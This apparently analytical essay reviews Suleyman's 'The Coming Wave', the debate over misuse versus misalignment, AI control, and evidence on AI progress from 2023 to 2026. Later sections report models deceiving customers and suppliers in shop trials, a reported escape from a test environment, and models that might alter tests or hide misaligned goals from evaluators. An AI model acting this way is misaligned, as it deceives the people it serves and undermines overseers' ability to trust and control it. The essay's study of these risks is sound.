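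Gregory also argues that if AI wipes out call-centre jobs in a region that depends on them, containing advanced AI will not help the people who live there. This is slightly unfair, because Suleyman does offer ideas on tax, which Giansiracusa had praised in the *Washington Post*. But Gregory is right that limits on future systems do little about harm from present ones.

### The author's interest

Shapiro notes that Suleyman does not support a moratorium on AI, and adds in brackets that "he did just start a new AI company". He also calls Suleyman "strikingly and conveniently optimistic". Suleyman was raising money to build the technology and promoting his company in the same months that he was warning against it. VentureBeat's *DeepMind cofounder is tired of knee-jerk bad takes about AI* introduced him as an author promoting his book and as the head of a company whose funding had "set off fireworks"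 in June.

Some of his public remarks seem to conflict with that position. In October 2023 he told Steve Inskeep, in an interview carried by KALW (2023), that people had to start thinking about the precautionary principle and that strong governments were needed. In its strict form, the principle requires developers to show that a product is safe before they go ahead, so Inflection would have had to prove that its next models were safe before training them. Suleyman presumably meant something milder, in which governments prepare early while companies continue their work.

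TIME (2023) reported that Suleyman thought AI development would need some kind of pause before laboratories went too far towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that this point had not yet come. In the book, he defines AGI as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Before that, he expects "artificial capable intelligence", which can do a wide range of complex tasks but is far from fully general.

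The dangers Suleyman stresses most do not require AGI. A criminal who wants help with extortion or making a pathogen needs only a capable system, so a pause just before AGI would come after those dangers had arrived. Such a pause would address the risk of machines escaping human control much better than the risk of people misusing them, which is the main subject of his book.

He deferred his restriction on open release in a similar way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he said he had taken "a lot of heat" for his views on open-source AI, and explained that he meant future generations of models, not current ones. There is a reasonable case for this, since later models will be more dangerous. But deferring both the pause and the limit on open release also meant that neither would interfere with anyone's business in 2023,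 including his own.

Suleyman's financial interest does not show that his arguments are wrong, since a moratorium may be a bad idea even if he would lose money by it. His interest matters most where readers have to take his word, such as on when a pause will become necessary, because outsiders cannot check how close the laboratories are to that point. It matters much less for the price of DNA synthesisers, which anyone can look up. His views also do not all plainly favour him, since government licences would have bound his own company too.

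In the first chapter, Suleyman admits to a technologist's bias toward thinking that AI matters, but he does not mention the bias of an owner who profits from it. He does write that responsibility has to begin "with my peers and me", and in the chapter on the containment problem he says that the difficulty of predicting consequences does not get technologists "off the hook".

His fuller defence is the fourth step, that "credible critics must become practitioners". He thinks critics who only write oversight frameworks or op-eds calling for regulation put too much faith in such writing. Mitcham and Fuchs observe that he offers himself as the model, because he pressed for ethics and safety alongside profit when he helped found DeepMind.

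This is partly right. People who have trained a large model know which safeguards are practical, and a government that employs nobody with that experience will have to believe whatever companies tell it. But that does not mean critics need to build the product. Doctors did not have to make cigarettes to establish that smoking causes cancer, and a nuclear inspector does not need to have built a bomb. Each new company also adds a competitor to a race that Suleyman already thinks is too fast.

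Also, a builder's good intentions matter only while the builder is in charge, and by March 2024 Suleyman had left both AI companies he co-founded.

### Whether the warning and the optimism conflict

Suleyman anticipates the charge of inconsistency. He writes that if the book feels contradictory, partly positive and partly foreboding, this is "the most honest assessment of where we are". He calls himself "by default, an optimist" and describes technology as the engine of progress. This comes close to techno-optimism, the belief that technological progress is the main source of human improvement and should continue. But he told 80,000 Hours that asking whether he is an optimist or a pessimist is a "terrible framing" and that he considers himself neither.

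Suleyman is right that alarm and optimism can go together, and his own alarm depends on his optimism about what AI can do. Governments could give up CFCs because industry had cheap substitutes, and they could give up AI just as easily if it were equally dispensable. Suleyman expects AI to help produce clean energy and treatments for intractable diseases, which is a large part of why he thinks nobody will renounce it.

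His hope that the ten steps will succeed needs a different defence. Naughton's line from Gramsci provides part of it, because optimism of the will is a decision to try, and people can sensibly try things that will probably fail. A surgeon may operate on a patient whose chances are poor, but she should compare the operation with the alternatives. Suleyman makes this comparison unevenly. He rejects a moratorium partly because he doubts that it would hold, yet he recommends a treaty that faces the same difficulty.

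One of Suleyman's own examples shows the limits of his other argument against a moratorium, that stagnant societies tend to collapse. Tokugawa Japan kept out most foreign technology and remained largely peaceful for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and exposed how far it had fallen behind. Japan's experience is a good reason for one country not to stop while its rivals carry on. It is a much weaker reason against a pause that all the leading countries observe, and weaker still against one that covers only the largest AI models and leaves medicine, energy and the rest of science free to advance.

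## The objection that the book passes over misalignment

A few readers thought that *The Coming Wave*, a book about losing control of technology, should have given much more room to misalignment, the danger that an AI system's goals come out of training different from what its makers intended. Suleyman is mainly afraid of what people will do with AI models. In his typical catastrophe, someone with bad intentions gets a tool that lets one person do the damage of an army. Many AI safety researchers worry at least as much about a misaligned system that nobody has stolen or abused.

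### What Suleyman says about autonomy

Four features make the coming wave hard to contain, and autonomy is the only one that Suleyman and Bhaskar qualify when they introduce the four. They write that the technologies are "in some respects" increasingly autonomous. The chapter on the four features is 14 pages long, so autonomy gets about three or four. There Suleyman describes what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet humans keep them in zoos, and people who build something cleverer than themselves may end up in the gorillas' position. He grants that researchers are right to worry about this in the long run, and that nobody knows whether or when AI systems might slip out of human control. But his case for containment does not depend on this risk.

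Suleyman hardly mentions the danger of misalignment in the first chapter. His list of possible catastrophes ends with "unexplainable and yet seemingly omnipotent forces", which could mean AI systems that nobody controls, though he does not explain the phrase. The glossary has thirteen entries, including containment and artificial general intelligence, but none for alignment, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. The plainest early warning is in the prologue, which an AI system generated. It describes people creating systems beyond their control and finding themselves at the mercy of algorithms they do not understand.

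Suleyman's idea of failure also leads him away from misalignment. He writes that a technology fails, in a deeper sense, when it damages lives or makes societies ungovernable. He thinks such failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" and depends on how people govern and use it. That is sensible for cars or printing presses, but the fault in a misaligned AI system lies in the system itself, and even a careful laboratory with good intentions could produce such a system. Suleyman could reply that whether anyone looks for the fault before release depends on governance. That is true, but engineers would still need to know how to remove it.

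The chapter on the containment problem has the same slant. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the makers of a technology soon lose control over the path it takes. Their examples are Alan Turing, who could not have foreseen social media, and the architects of the atomic bomb, who could no more stop a nuclear war than Henry Ford could stop a car accident. In these examples, other people used the invention in ways its makers had not planned, and the invention had no goals of its own.

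Suleyman knew the argument about misalignment well. In the chapter on the ten steps, he discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for AI systems that remain uncertain about what people want and so keep checking. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalled attending a 2011 conference in Oxford that may have been the first proper meeting on AGI safety. He therefore said little about misalignment deliberately, and he explained this decision to several interviewers.

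### Peter McCluskey's review

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI and forecasting, reviewed the book on LessWrong in September 2023 and guessed that it would change the minds of perhaps 2 per cent of its readers. His review is the fullest response from the online community that argues about AI safety. There are few others, perhaps partly because safety researchers already knew the book's themes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, called the book "an absolutely bracing read" but told regular listeners that they would find its themes very familiar.

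McCluskey finds Suleyman vague about what failure would look like. Late in the book, Suleyman mentions an existential risk to the species, but his tone is calmer than that phrase suggests. McCluskey suspects this is partly because Suleyman assumed most readers would not believe a more frightened author, and partly because he had resigned himself to humanity taking a big gamble.

He then complains that he "can only guess" what containment means from the measures Suleyman recommends. This is unfair, because the book explains the word in its glossary and first chapter. Suleyman also defined it in the week of publication, when he told Marketplace that people should always be able to slow down or completely stop any technology, at any stage of its development or use.

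McCluskey still has a point, because all these definitions describe a power people should have over technology without saying how to get it. The meaning of "containment" also changed with the occasion. Herrick (2023), in *Everyone will have their own AI soon*, quotes a description of "red teaming" as the current model for containment. In red teaming, developers attack their own AI model to find its faults before the public does. Red teaming is a useful test of one product, but it does nothing to stop a technology from spreading across the world.

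McCluskey's most serious complaint is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Suleyman advises against this and against autonomy, but McCluskey says he "devotes just one sentence to that". McCluskey wonders whether Suleyman thinks these rules matter no more than his ban on using AI in elections, and answers "Maybe". He also finds that Suleyman writes plenty about why containment in general is hard but little about whether some rules are easier to enforce than others.

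The question of enforcement is a good one, because a ban on self-improvement would be much harder to write than a ban on electioneering. In 2023, programmers were already using AI to help write software, including software for building AI. No obvious line separates that from a system that designs its successor while people watch, and a company could move from one to the other over several years without ever deciding to. Suleyman would have needed much more than a sentence to say where regulators should draw the line.

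McCluskey comments on what he calls an arbitrary sample of the book's recommendations. He also doubts the Apollo programme for safety, but for a different reason from Mitcham and Fuchs, who think it could never be finished. He thinks a big central project might suit research whose goal people roughly agree on, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. But researchers do not agree about how to give an AI system its goals. The leading method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This becomes risky once the model does work that its raters cannot judge. McCluskey thinks the method is good enough only if alignment is fairly easy. If one huge programme adopted it, researchers might stop looking for something safer.

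This objection applies more to the Apollo name than to spending on that scale. A government could spend as much as Apollo cost and divide it among hundreds of groups with competing ideas. But large funders tend to settle on a favourite method, and applicants soon learn which one it is.

Suleyman also wants computer security that limits the copying of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. McCluskey compares such limits to telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide and may help to prevent cancer. He does not see how the limits could work without drastic restrictions on where people use the weights, and he asks how anyone could be sure that an AI system would not copy its own weights.

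That question connects Suleyman's fear with the safety researchers'. A thief or a misaligned model could take a copy of the weights, and many of the same security measures would stop either. But a laboratory's staff may ask the model to help run the computers that store the weights, whereas they give the thief no access.

Suleyman proposes that AI companies report their failures as openly as airlines do. McCluskey thinks he is somewhat optimistic about how gradually failures will become more serious. Airlines can learn from a crash because it destroys one aircraft and leaves thousands flying. Nobody knows whether the first disaster caused by a misaligned system would leave as much room for learning. Suleyman also advises critics to help build AI. McCluskey says this advice relies on controversial assumptions that Suleyman does not adequately explain.

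McCluskey does not think Suleyman understates every danger. He doubts Suleyman's prediction that mass unemployment would wreck tax receipts just when people needed welfare most. He argues that many governments coped with a sudden loss of jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, at least for a year, and that taxes on the gains from AI companies' shares might replace taxes on wages.

McCluskey also thinks that an ordinary reader would struggle to tell Suleyman's warnings from the usual hype. He sympathises, because the year before he had mostly failed to persuade a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, that AI would transform the world in a decade or so. He would have drawn a graph of how general AI systems had become, reaching human level in the early 2030s, though he admits that the numbers would be somewhat arbitrary. A decade earlier, a program that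 could play Go would have been useless at chess, whereas by 2023 developers were putting much of their effort into suppressing unwanted abilities. He also compares AI with nanotechnology. Fifteen years after Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in a 1986 book, a few investors were considering putting a few million dollars into it, while in 2022 investors put billions into AI start-ups.

McCluskey still gives the book four stars, mainly because a reputable authority was seriously trying to convince ordinary people that big changes were coming. He calls the advice "vaguely good, but likely too ordinary" for the size of the challenge, and says readers can stop partway through because nearly all the book's value is in the first third or half. He also noticed that Suleyman seemed to emphasize the risks more in podcasts than in the book. Since publicity may influence more people than the book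 itself, McCluskey expected its release to do a good deal of good.

A reader who publishes book notes as jd2504 briefly made a related comment, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others, had described the urgency of containing AI better than Suleyman had. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* discuss at length what a system smarter than people would try to do, which Suleyman mostly leaves out. But jd2504 also credited Suleyman for the regulatory proposals in his last chapter, and said that he has worked on the subject for as long as anyone.

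### Why Suleyman put misuse first

Suleyman gave his reasons in his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, released on 1 September 2023, four days before the book. He distinguished "misuse", in which people with bad intentions use AI to do harm, from "autonomy", in which a system acts without human direction and perhaps against human wishes. He thought misuse was an immediate problem and the danger from autonomy was about a decade away. He meant "a decade" loosely, as the medium term, because he does not think anyone can predict such things to within a year or two. He also thought there was a more than trivial chance of some kind of existential threat within that time.

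Wiblin thought this was hard to reconcile with Suleyman's forecast for his Amazon test, in which an AI system starts with $100,000 and has to make $1 million. In the passage McCluskey quotes, Suleyman expects AI to pass within a year with minor human help, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years". Suleyman told Wiblin that a person would still have to register the company and look after the bank account. That explains why he was not worried about the next two years, but not why a system that could run a business by itself in 2028 would become dangerous only around 2033.

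He might answer that following an instruction to make money differs from choosing one's own goals. He told Wiblin that he was worried about systems designed to set their own goals, use any tool without oversight, rewrite their own code and retrain themselves. But a system can do damage while pursuing exactly the goal its owner gave it. If a shopkeeper tells an AI system to make $1 million, the system might choose to forge reviews and break into rivals' computers because it finds that this works better than selling good products.

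Suleyman also had technical reasons for optimism. He said critics of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had expected such systems always to be racist and toxic, but developers had found larger models easier to steer. As evidence, he said his own chatbot, Pi, resisted every known trick for getting a chatbot to break its rules. He was therefore not worried about training much larger models, even though he expected Inflection to train one within 18 months that was up to a hundred times larger than the leading models of the day.

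Suleyman's observation about larger models was fair, as anyone who used chatbots in both 2020 and 2023 could see. But Pi was a weak test, because Inflection had deliberately kept it from being a general system and it did not write code. A chatbot's politeness in conversation does not show how it would behave with a bank account, a web browser and a week of work to finish alone. His conclusion that training runs were safe depended on keeping such abilities out of the models, and his competitors had strong incentives to add them.

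Suleyman also rejected the usual picture of how an AI system escapes. He told Wiblin that he was not in the camp that expects a model to get "out of the box", deceive people and talk them into giving it more resources. He called this anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as though it had human motives, and thought it was a distraction. His worry about the language was reasonable, because words like "deceive" encourage people to imagine a villain, but the underlying concern doesn't depend on the machine having human motives. If training rewards a program for passing tests, and altering the tests is easier than solving the problems, the program may learn to alter them.

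Suleyman soon used anthropomorphism himself. Fudzilla's *Top Vole declares AI newest wave of creation* reports a 2024 talk in which he said that "tools" was too weak a word for AI systems. He argued that to contain the wave, people should start to think of these systems as "a new kind of digital species". He offered this as a metaphor, but it invites questions about what the new species will want.

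He also had a tactical reason for avoiding the subject. He told 80,000 Hours that national security officials think in terms of hostile people and threats to the state, so talking to them about misuse works. The "obsession with superintelligence" had instead led many officials to decide that the whole subject was speculative and not for them. People with no technical background who had barely heard of AGI would ask him about paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment, associated with Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them.

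The book's reception suggests that Suleyman judged this audience well. Former ministers and security specialists recommended it, and Giansiracusa praised it in the *Washington Post* for leaving out robot takeovers. Yet in the conversation where he gave his reason, Suleyman also said that talk of superintelligence had been premature in 2015, 2018 and even 2020, but that persuading people had since become easy because anyone could try a chatbot and imagine it ten or a hundred times better. By his own account, then, the tactical reason for silence had mostly gone by the time the book came out. Gates, who is not an alignment specialist, named the control problem as a separate risk when he recommended the book the following year.

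Wiblin's last question was whether misalignment was urgent even if it was ten years away, since solving it might take that long. Suleyman apologised if he had seemed to trivialise it, and said he had only been talking about how to discuss such things in public. He called it "a super critical issue" and said the field needed ten times as many people working on it. He and his critics therefore agreed that the research was needed, but disagreed about whether a popular book should prepare its readers for the problem. Readers who never heard the interview would not learn how seriously he took it.

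His other remarks that month also complicate the distinction between misuse and autonomy. He told Wiblin that Inflection was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement, or trying to build a superintelligence. Two weeks later he told MIT Technology Review that people would soon give an AI a "general, high-level goal" and that it would use all its tools to reach it, talking to other people and other AIs as it went (interview partly reproduced on the blog Climateer Invest, 2023). He said this was the plan for Pi. He could maintain that such a system is not autonomous because a person sets the goal, but it would go well beyond the chatbot he had offered as proof of good behaviour.

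According to OODAloop's *DeepMind's cofounder* (2023), Suleyman also told the same interviewer that he wanted robust regulation and did not think it would be hard to achieve. That might surprise readers of his book, whose first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible."

### Stuart Russell's endorsement

Russell's endorsement of the book is the best evidence against the charge that Suleyman neglected misalignment. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that the standard way of building AI is dangerous because it gives a machine a fixed objective that people may specify badly. He proposes machines that are unsure what people want, so that they would have reason to ask before acting and to let someone switch them off. On the website for The Coming Wave, he says that the book deals with "how to retain power over entities far more powerful than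 ourselves".

Russell works on this question, and it is a rather generous description of Suleyman's book. The powerful entities in *The Coming Wave* are mostly people who have acquired new tools, companies that have outgrown their governments, and states that watch everyone. But Russell's reading isn't far-fetched, because Suleyman wants it to be possible to shut down any technology at any stage, and a working off switch for AI systems would be as useful against a misaligned model as against one used by a criminal. Audits and limits on chips would also help against both.

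Other endorsers saw the same question in the book. Jeffrey Sachs asks whether people can control these technologies before the technologies control them, and Martha Minow hopes that people will guide innovations "rather than be controlled by them". Esvelt's remark about catastrophes that anyone could cause is much closer to what Suleyman emphasizes.

Russell did not say that the book dealt adequately with alignment, and his two-line endorsement can't show that he thought so. He also disagreed with Suleyman on at least one large question. Suleyman rejects moratoriums, but in March 2023 Russell had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Russell probably approved of the book because it brought many more readers to the subject, much as McCluskey did when he gave it four stars.

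### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman had a chance to say more about misalignment in the eight-page afterword to the 2025 paperback, where he welcomes the British safety institute among other government measures. The institute tests AI models for signs that they could escape control, as well as for misuse. But the publisher's description of the new edition still presents the original dilemma between "unprecedented harms" and overbearing surveillance.

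Suleyman changed his emphasis much more clearly that November, when he announced that he was leading a team at Microsoft to build superintelligence. In 2023 he had told Wiblin that he was not trying to build a superintelligence and that talk of it had been a distraction. In his essay for Microsoft AI, he defines superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. He asks how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system that its makers intend to keep getting smarter than they are. Because such a system could go on improving itself, he says, people would have to contain and align it continuously, "in perpetuity".

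Suleyman states the problem McCluskey raised very plainly. Recursive self-improvement, on which the book gave one sentence of advice, had become central to his argument. He still held his earlier fear, since he adds that every laboratory, start-up and government must take part in the work, and that criminals and "crazy garage tinkerers" would still have to be dealt with.

His answer is what he calls humanist superintelligence. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a shorter version of the argument for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) rejects a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself" towards whatever purpose it develops. He wants separate systems that are each better than any human in one field, with real limits on their autonomy. His example is Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, which scored 85 per cent on the published case challenges of the *New England Journal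 of Medicine*, whereas he says human doctors manage about 20 per cent at most. He thinks a set of such specialised systems would be easier to contain and align than one general system.

This argument is sound for a program that reads a patient's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. Such a program needs no power to spend money, send messages or change its own code, so a mistake in its goals could do only limited harm. The argument is harder to extend to his other examples, such as the AI companion he wants everyone to have, which would help people learn, get things done and carry the burdens of everyday life. Such a companion would have to be quite general and would need access to much of its user's life.

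The plan also has to work despite competition, and Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely. He says he rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios reported that he expected his team to need a year or two to produce frontier models, and Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted a culture devoted to "the absolute frontier". Even if a company aiming for the frontier does not think of itself as racing, its rivals will see little difference.

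Opinions of his motives varied. In Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, the reporter judged his concern about safety genuine, since he had talked about it long before ChatGPT, but also saw a business reason for it. Microsoft mainly sells to companies, which want software that automates complicated tasks without much costly customisation, and AI that stays under human control suits them. This may make Microsoft more likely to keep its promise. But the same customers also want systems that finish long tasks unaided, which gives Microsoft a commercial reason to reduce human control.

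In a Bloomberg interview that Movistar Plus+ (2025) excerpted, Suleyman pointed to Microsoft's record, saying that it had earned its reputation over 50 years by being careful and that 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies used its products. A record of running email reliably is some reason to expect good security, but it is little evidence of whether the company can align a superintelligence. Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* reports that sceptics question whether safety pledges can withstand competition. Suleyman has said that staying at the frontier will cost hundreds of billions of dollars over the next decade, and shareholders will expect a return on that.

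### Containment before alignment

In the same weeks, Suleyman made his firmest promise. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. He called containment and alignment "red lines", requirements the company must meet before releasing superintelligent tools.

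The wording requires both properties only before release, so a company could still train and test a system that has neither, and a misaligned system could do harm while still inside the laboratory. Suleyman's promise to stop development covers that case only if somebody at Microsoft recognises the danger early enough. In 2023 he had made Wiblin a similar promise, to step back from autonomy and recursive self-improvement when the time came. Both times he left the developer to decide when that time had come.

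By January 2026, according to a short online report, *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman was urging the industry to prioritise containment over alignment and to establish control before trust. This fits his remarks on X, where he compared alignment without enforceable limits to asking nicely.

Part of the safety field works from a similar premise. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, have developed an approach called AI control, in which developers assume that a model may be working against them and build monitoring and limits that would hold even then. The attraction is that engineers can test a limit by telling a model, or a team of people playing the part of a misaligned model, to try to get round it and counting how often the attempt succeeds. They have no comparable test of whether a model has good intentions, because a misaligned model with a reason to hide its goals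 might behave as well as an aligned one when tested.

The case against relying on containment is that it gets weaker as systems get more capable, while alignment, if anyone achieved it, would not have to. Suleyman's essay concerns systems that are meant to become more intelligent than the people containing them. Those people would have to anticipate every way a system could escape, while the system would need to find only one they had missed. A model with no tools and no connection to the outside world is safe but not very useful, and each tool a company adds to make it worth buying also gives it a new way to escape.

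Putting containment first is therefore a good policy for systems that people can still outwit, but not for the superintelligence Suleyman says he wants to build, unless researchers use the time it gains to make progress on alignment. They may not have much time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into another company's systems, according to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026).

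## What events since 2023 show about the disputed claims

Readers of *The Coming Wave* disagreed from the week it came out about how fast AI is improving, which affects how much time researchers have to work on alignment. They also disagreed about whether anyone can contain a system that isn't aligned and whether the book's ten steps were realistic. Events in the three years since have provided evidence on all three questions, though much better evidence on some than on others.

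### Whether another AI winter has come

Shapiro thought in 2023 that AI might stall, as it had before, and give societies time to adapt. The best-known evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

For most of its tasks, which cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays experienced professionals to do the work and times them. A model then tries each task six times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length, or time horizon, at which the chance of success falls to 50 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours, since models are usually several times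 faster than people, or that it has a 50 per cent chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table shows how the figure has grown. All but the last row come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information.

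| Model | Released | Task length at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

GPT-4 was the leading model when the book came out. The time horizon has grown about 600-fold since then, counting a working week as 40 hours. Faisal puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

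Even people who expected fast progress were surprised. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would pass 40 hours. By March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is close to the top of her range, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

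METR's recent estimates are much less precise than its early ones. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few left that the model reliably failed. In May 2026 METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its researchers then built longer and more open-ended tasks, and on 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

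Critics think the measurement overstates AI's abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent pass mark ignores reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR concedes. A computer marks them, they require no collaboration, and mistakes have little consequence. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

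Data from inside AI companies partly support the critics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the longest real research tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time took about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one, and Naam found that the gap was widening.

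But OpenAI's data show continued improvement. Its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimated that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied widely with the type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users.

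Whether to use the 50 or the 80 per cent figure depends on which danger a reader has in mind. Unreliability, like slow adoption, is stronger evidence against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment than against Suleyman's fear of misuse. But reliability still matters to criminals, because failed attempts can alert the victim.

In 2023 Suleyman expected AI to reach human-level performance "across a very wide range of tasks" within three years, and that deadline passed in September 2026. He was right about many tasks with checkable answers but, so far, wrong about work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

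An AI winter is still possible, which is all Shapiro claimed. The main reason to expect progress to continue is that AI now helps to build AI. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that a METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and it saw no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration.

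The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the gain. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these interpretations because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

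Safety researchers have become much more frightened. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls such short timescales an outlier even among people who share his fears. These statements show what well-informed people believe, but they aren't independent evidence of the danger.

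Shapiro's suggestion would gain support if time horizons stayed flat for a year or two on tasks that METR can still measure, while companies kept spending. Answering the larger question of how near the danger is would require every leading company to publish success rates on its own real work, at 80 or 95 per cent reliability and by the same method. OpenAI and Google have started to do this.

### The million-dollar test

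Suleyman expected an AI system to pass his Amazon test, turning $100,000 into $1 million, with minor human help within about a year and probably unaided within three to five years. Counting from the book's publication, the first deadline fell in September 2024 and the second falls between September 2026 and September 2028.

Nobody has publicly reported an AI passing the test, with or without help, so the first half of the forecast appears to have failed. The deadline for the second half is still almost two years away. Since no company has announced a full attempt, the best evidence comes from smaller trials.

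*Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model ran a small shop, choosing stock, setting prices and answering customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one. It also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

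A second phase later in 2025, with newer models and better tools, mostly stopped the losses, but people could still talk the system into bad deals. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried a version in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away most of its inventory.

AI models have done better at running simulated shops. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test from Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed badly in some runs. In one, the model treated its business as closed, and when the daily fee was still charged, it tried to report this to the FBI as theft.

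In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a later version of the simulation, which covers a year. That is sixteen times the starting sum, more than the tenfold gain Suleyman asked for. But a seller can multiply $500 by running a single machine well. The simulation includes little of what a seller must do to multiply $100,000 in a few months, such as finding products that thousands of people want, competing with sellers who copy anything that works, and paying for advertising and returns.

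Andon Labs also noticed that Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. Nobody had told it to cheat, but it was trying to make as much money as it could and had found that dishonesty was profitable.

Current systems do worse on tests of longer professional work. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of tasks in eleven fields including finance, law, chip design and software, each with an eight-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.5 came first but completed only 12 per cent of the tasks, according to Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6 per cent, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered the leaders' scores by refusing some requests, but they cannot account for most of the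 failures in fields such as finance.

The Amazon forecast is easy to settle, since $100,000 is a trivial sum for a leading AI company. A company could announce a start date, open ten seller accounts because a single success might be luck, and record every time a person stepped in. An outside accountant should check the profits, and someone should check how the system earned them.

### The trial of novices in a laboratory

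The most direct evidence so far on Suleyman's fear of engineered viruses is a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to have access to leading AI chatbots or only to the internet.

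In the trial, 5.2 per cent of the group with AI completed the core tasks (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it (about five). The trial therefore found no sign that the chatbots helped novices to finish.

With so few people finishing, though, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

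These results count against the simplest version of the fear, that a chatbot could let anyone make a bioweapon. More than nine in ten novices failed even with a working laboratory and weeks to practise. A lack of hands-on skill seems to have held them back, as some of the doubters at Suleyman's seminar might have expected.

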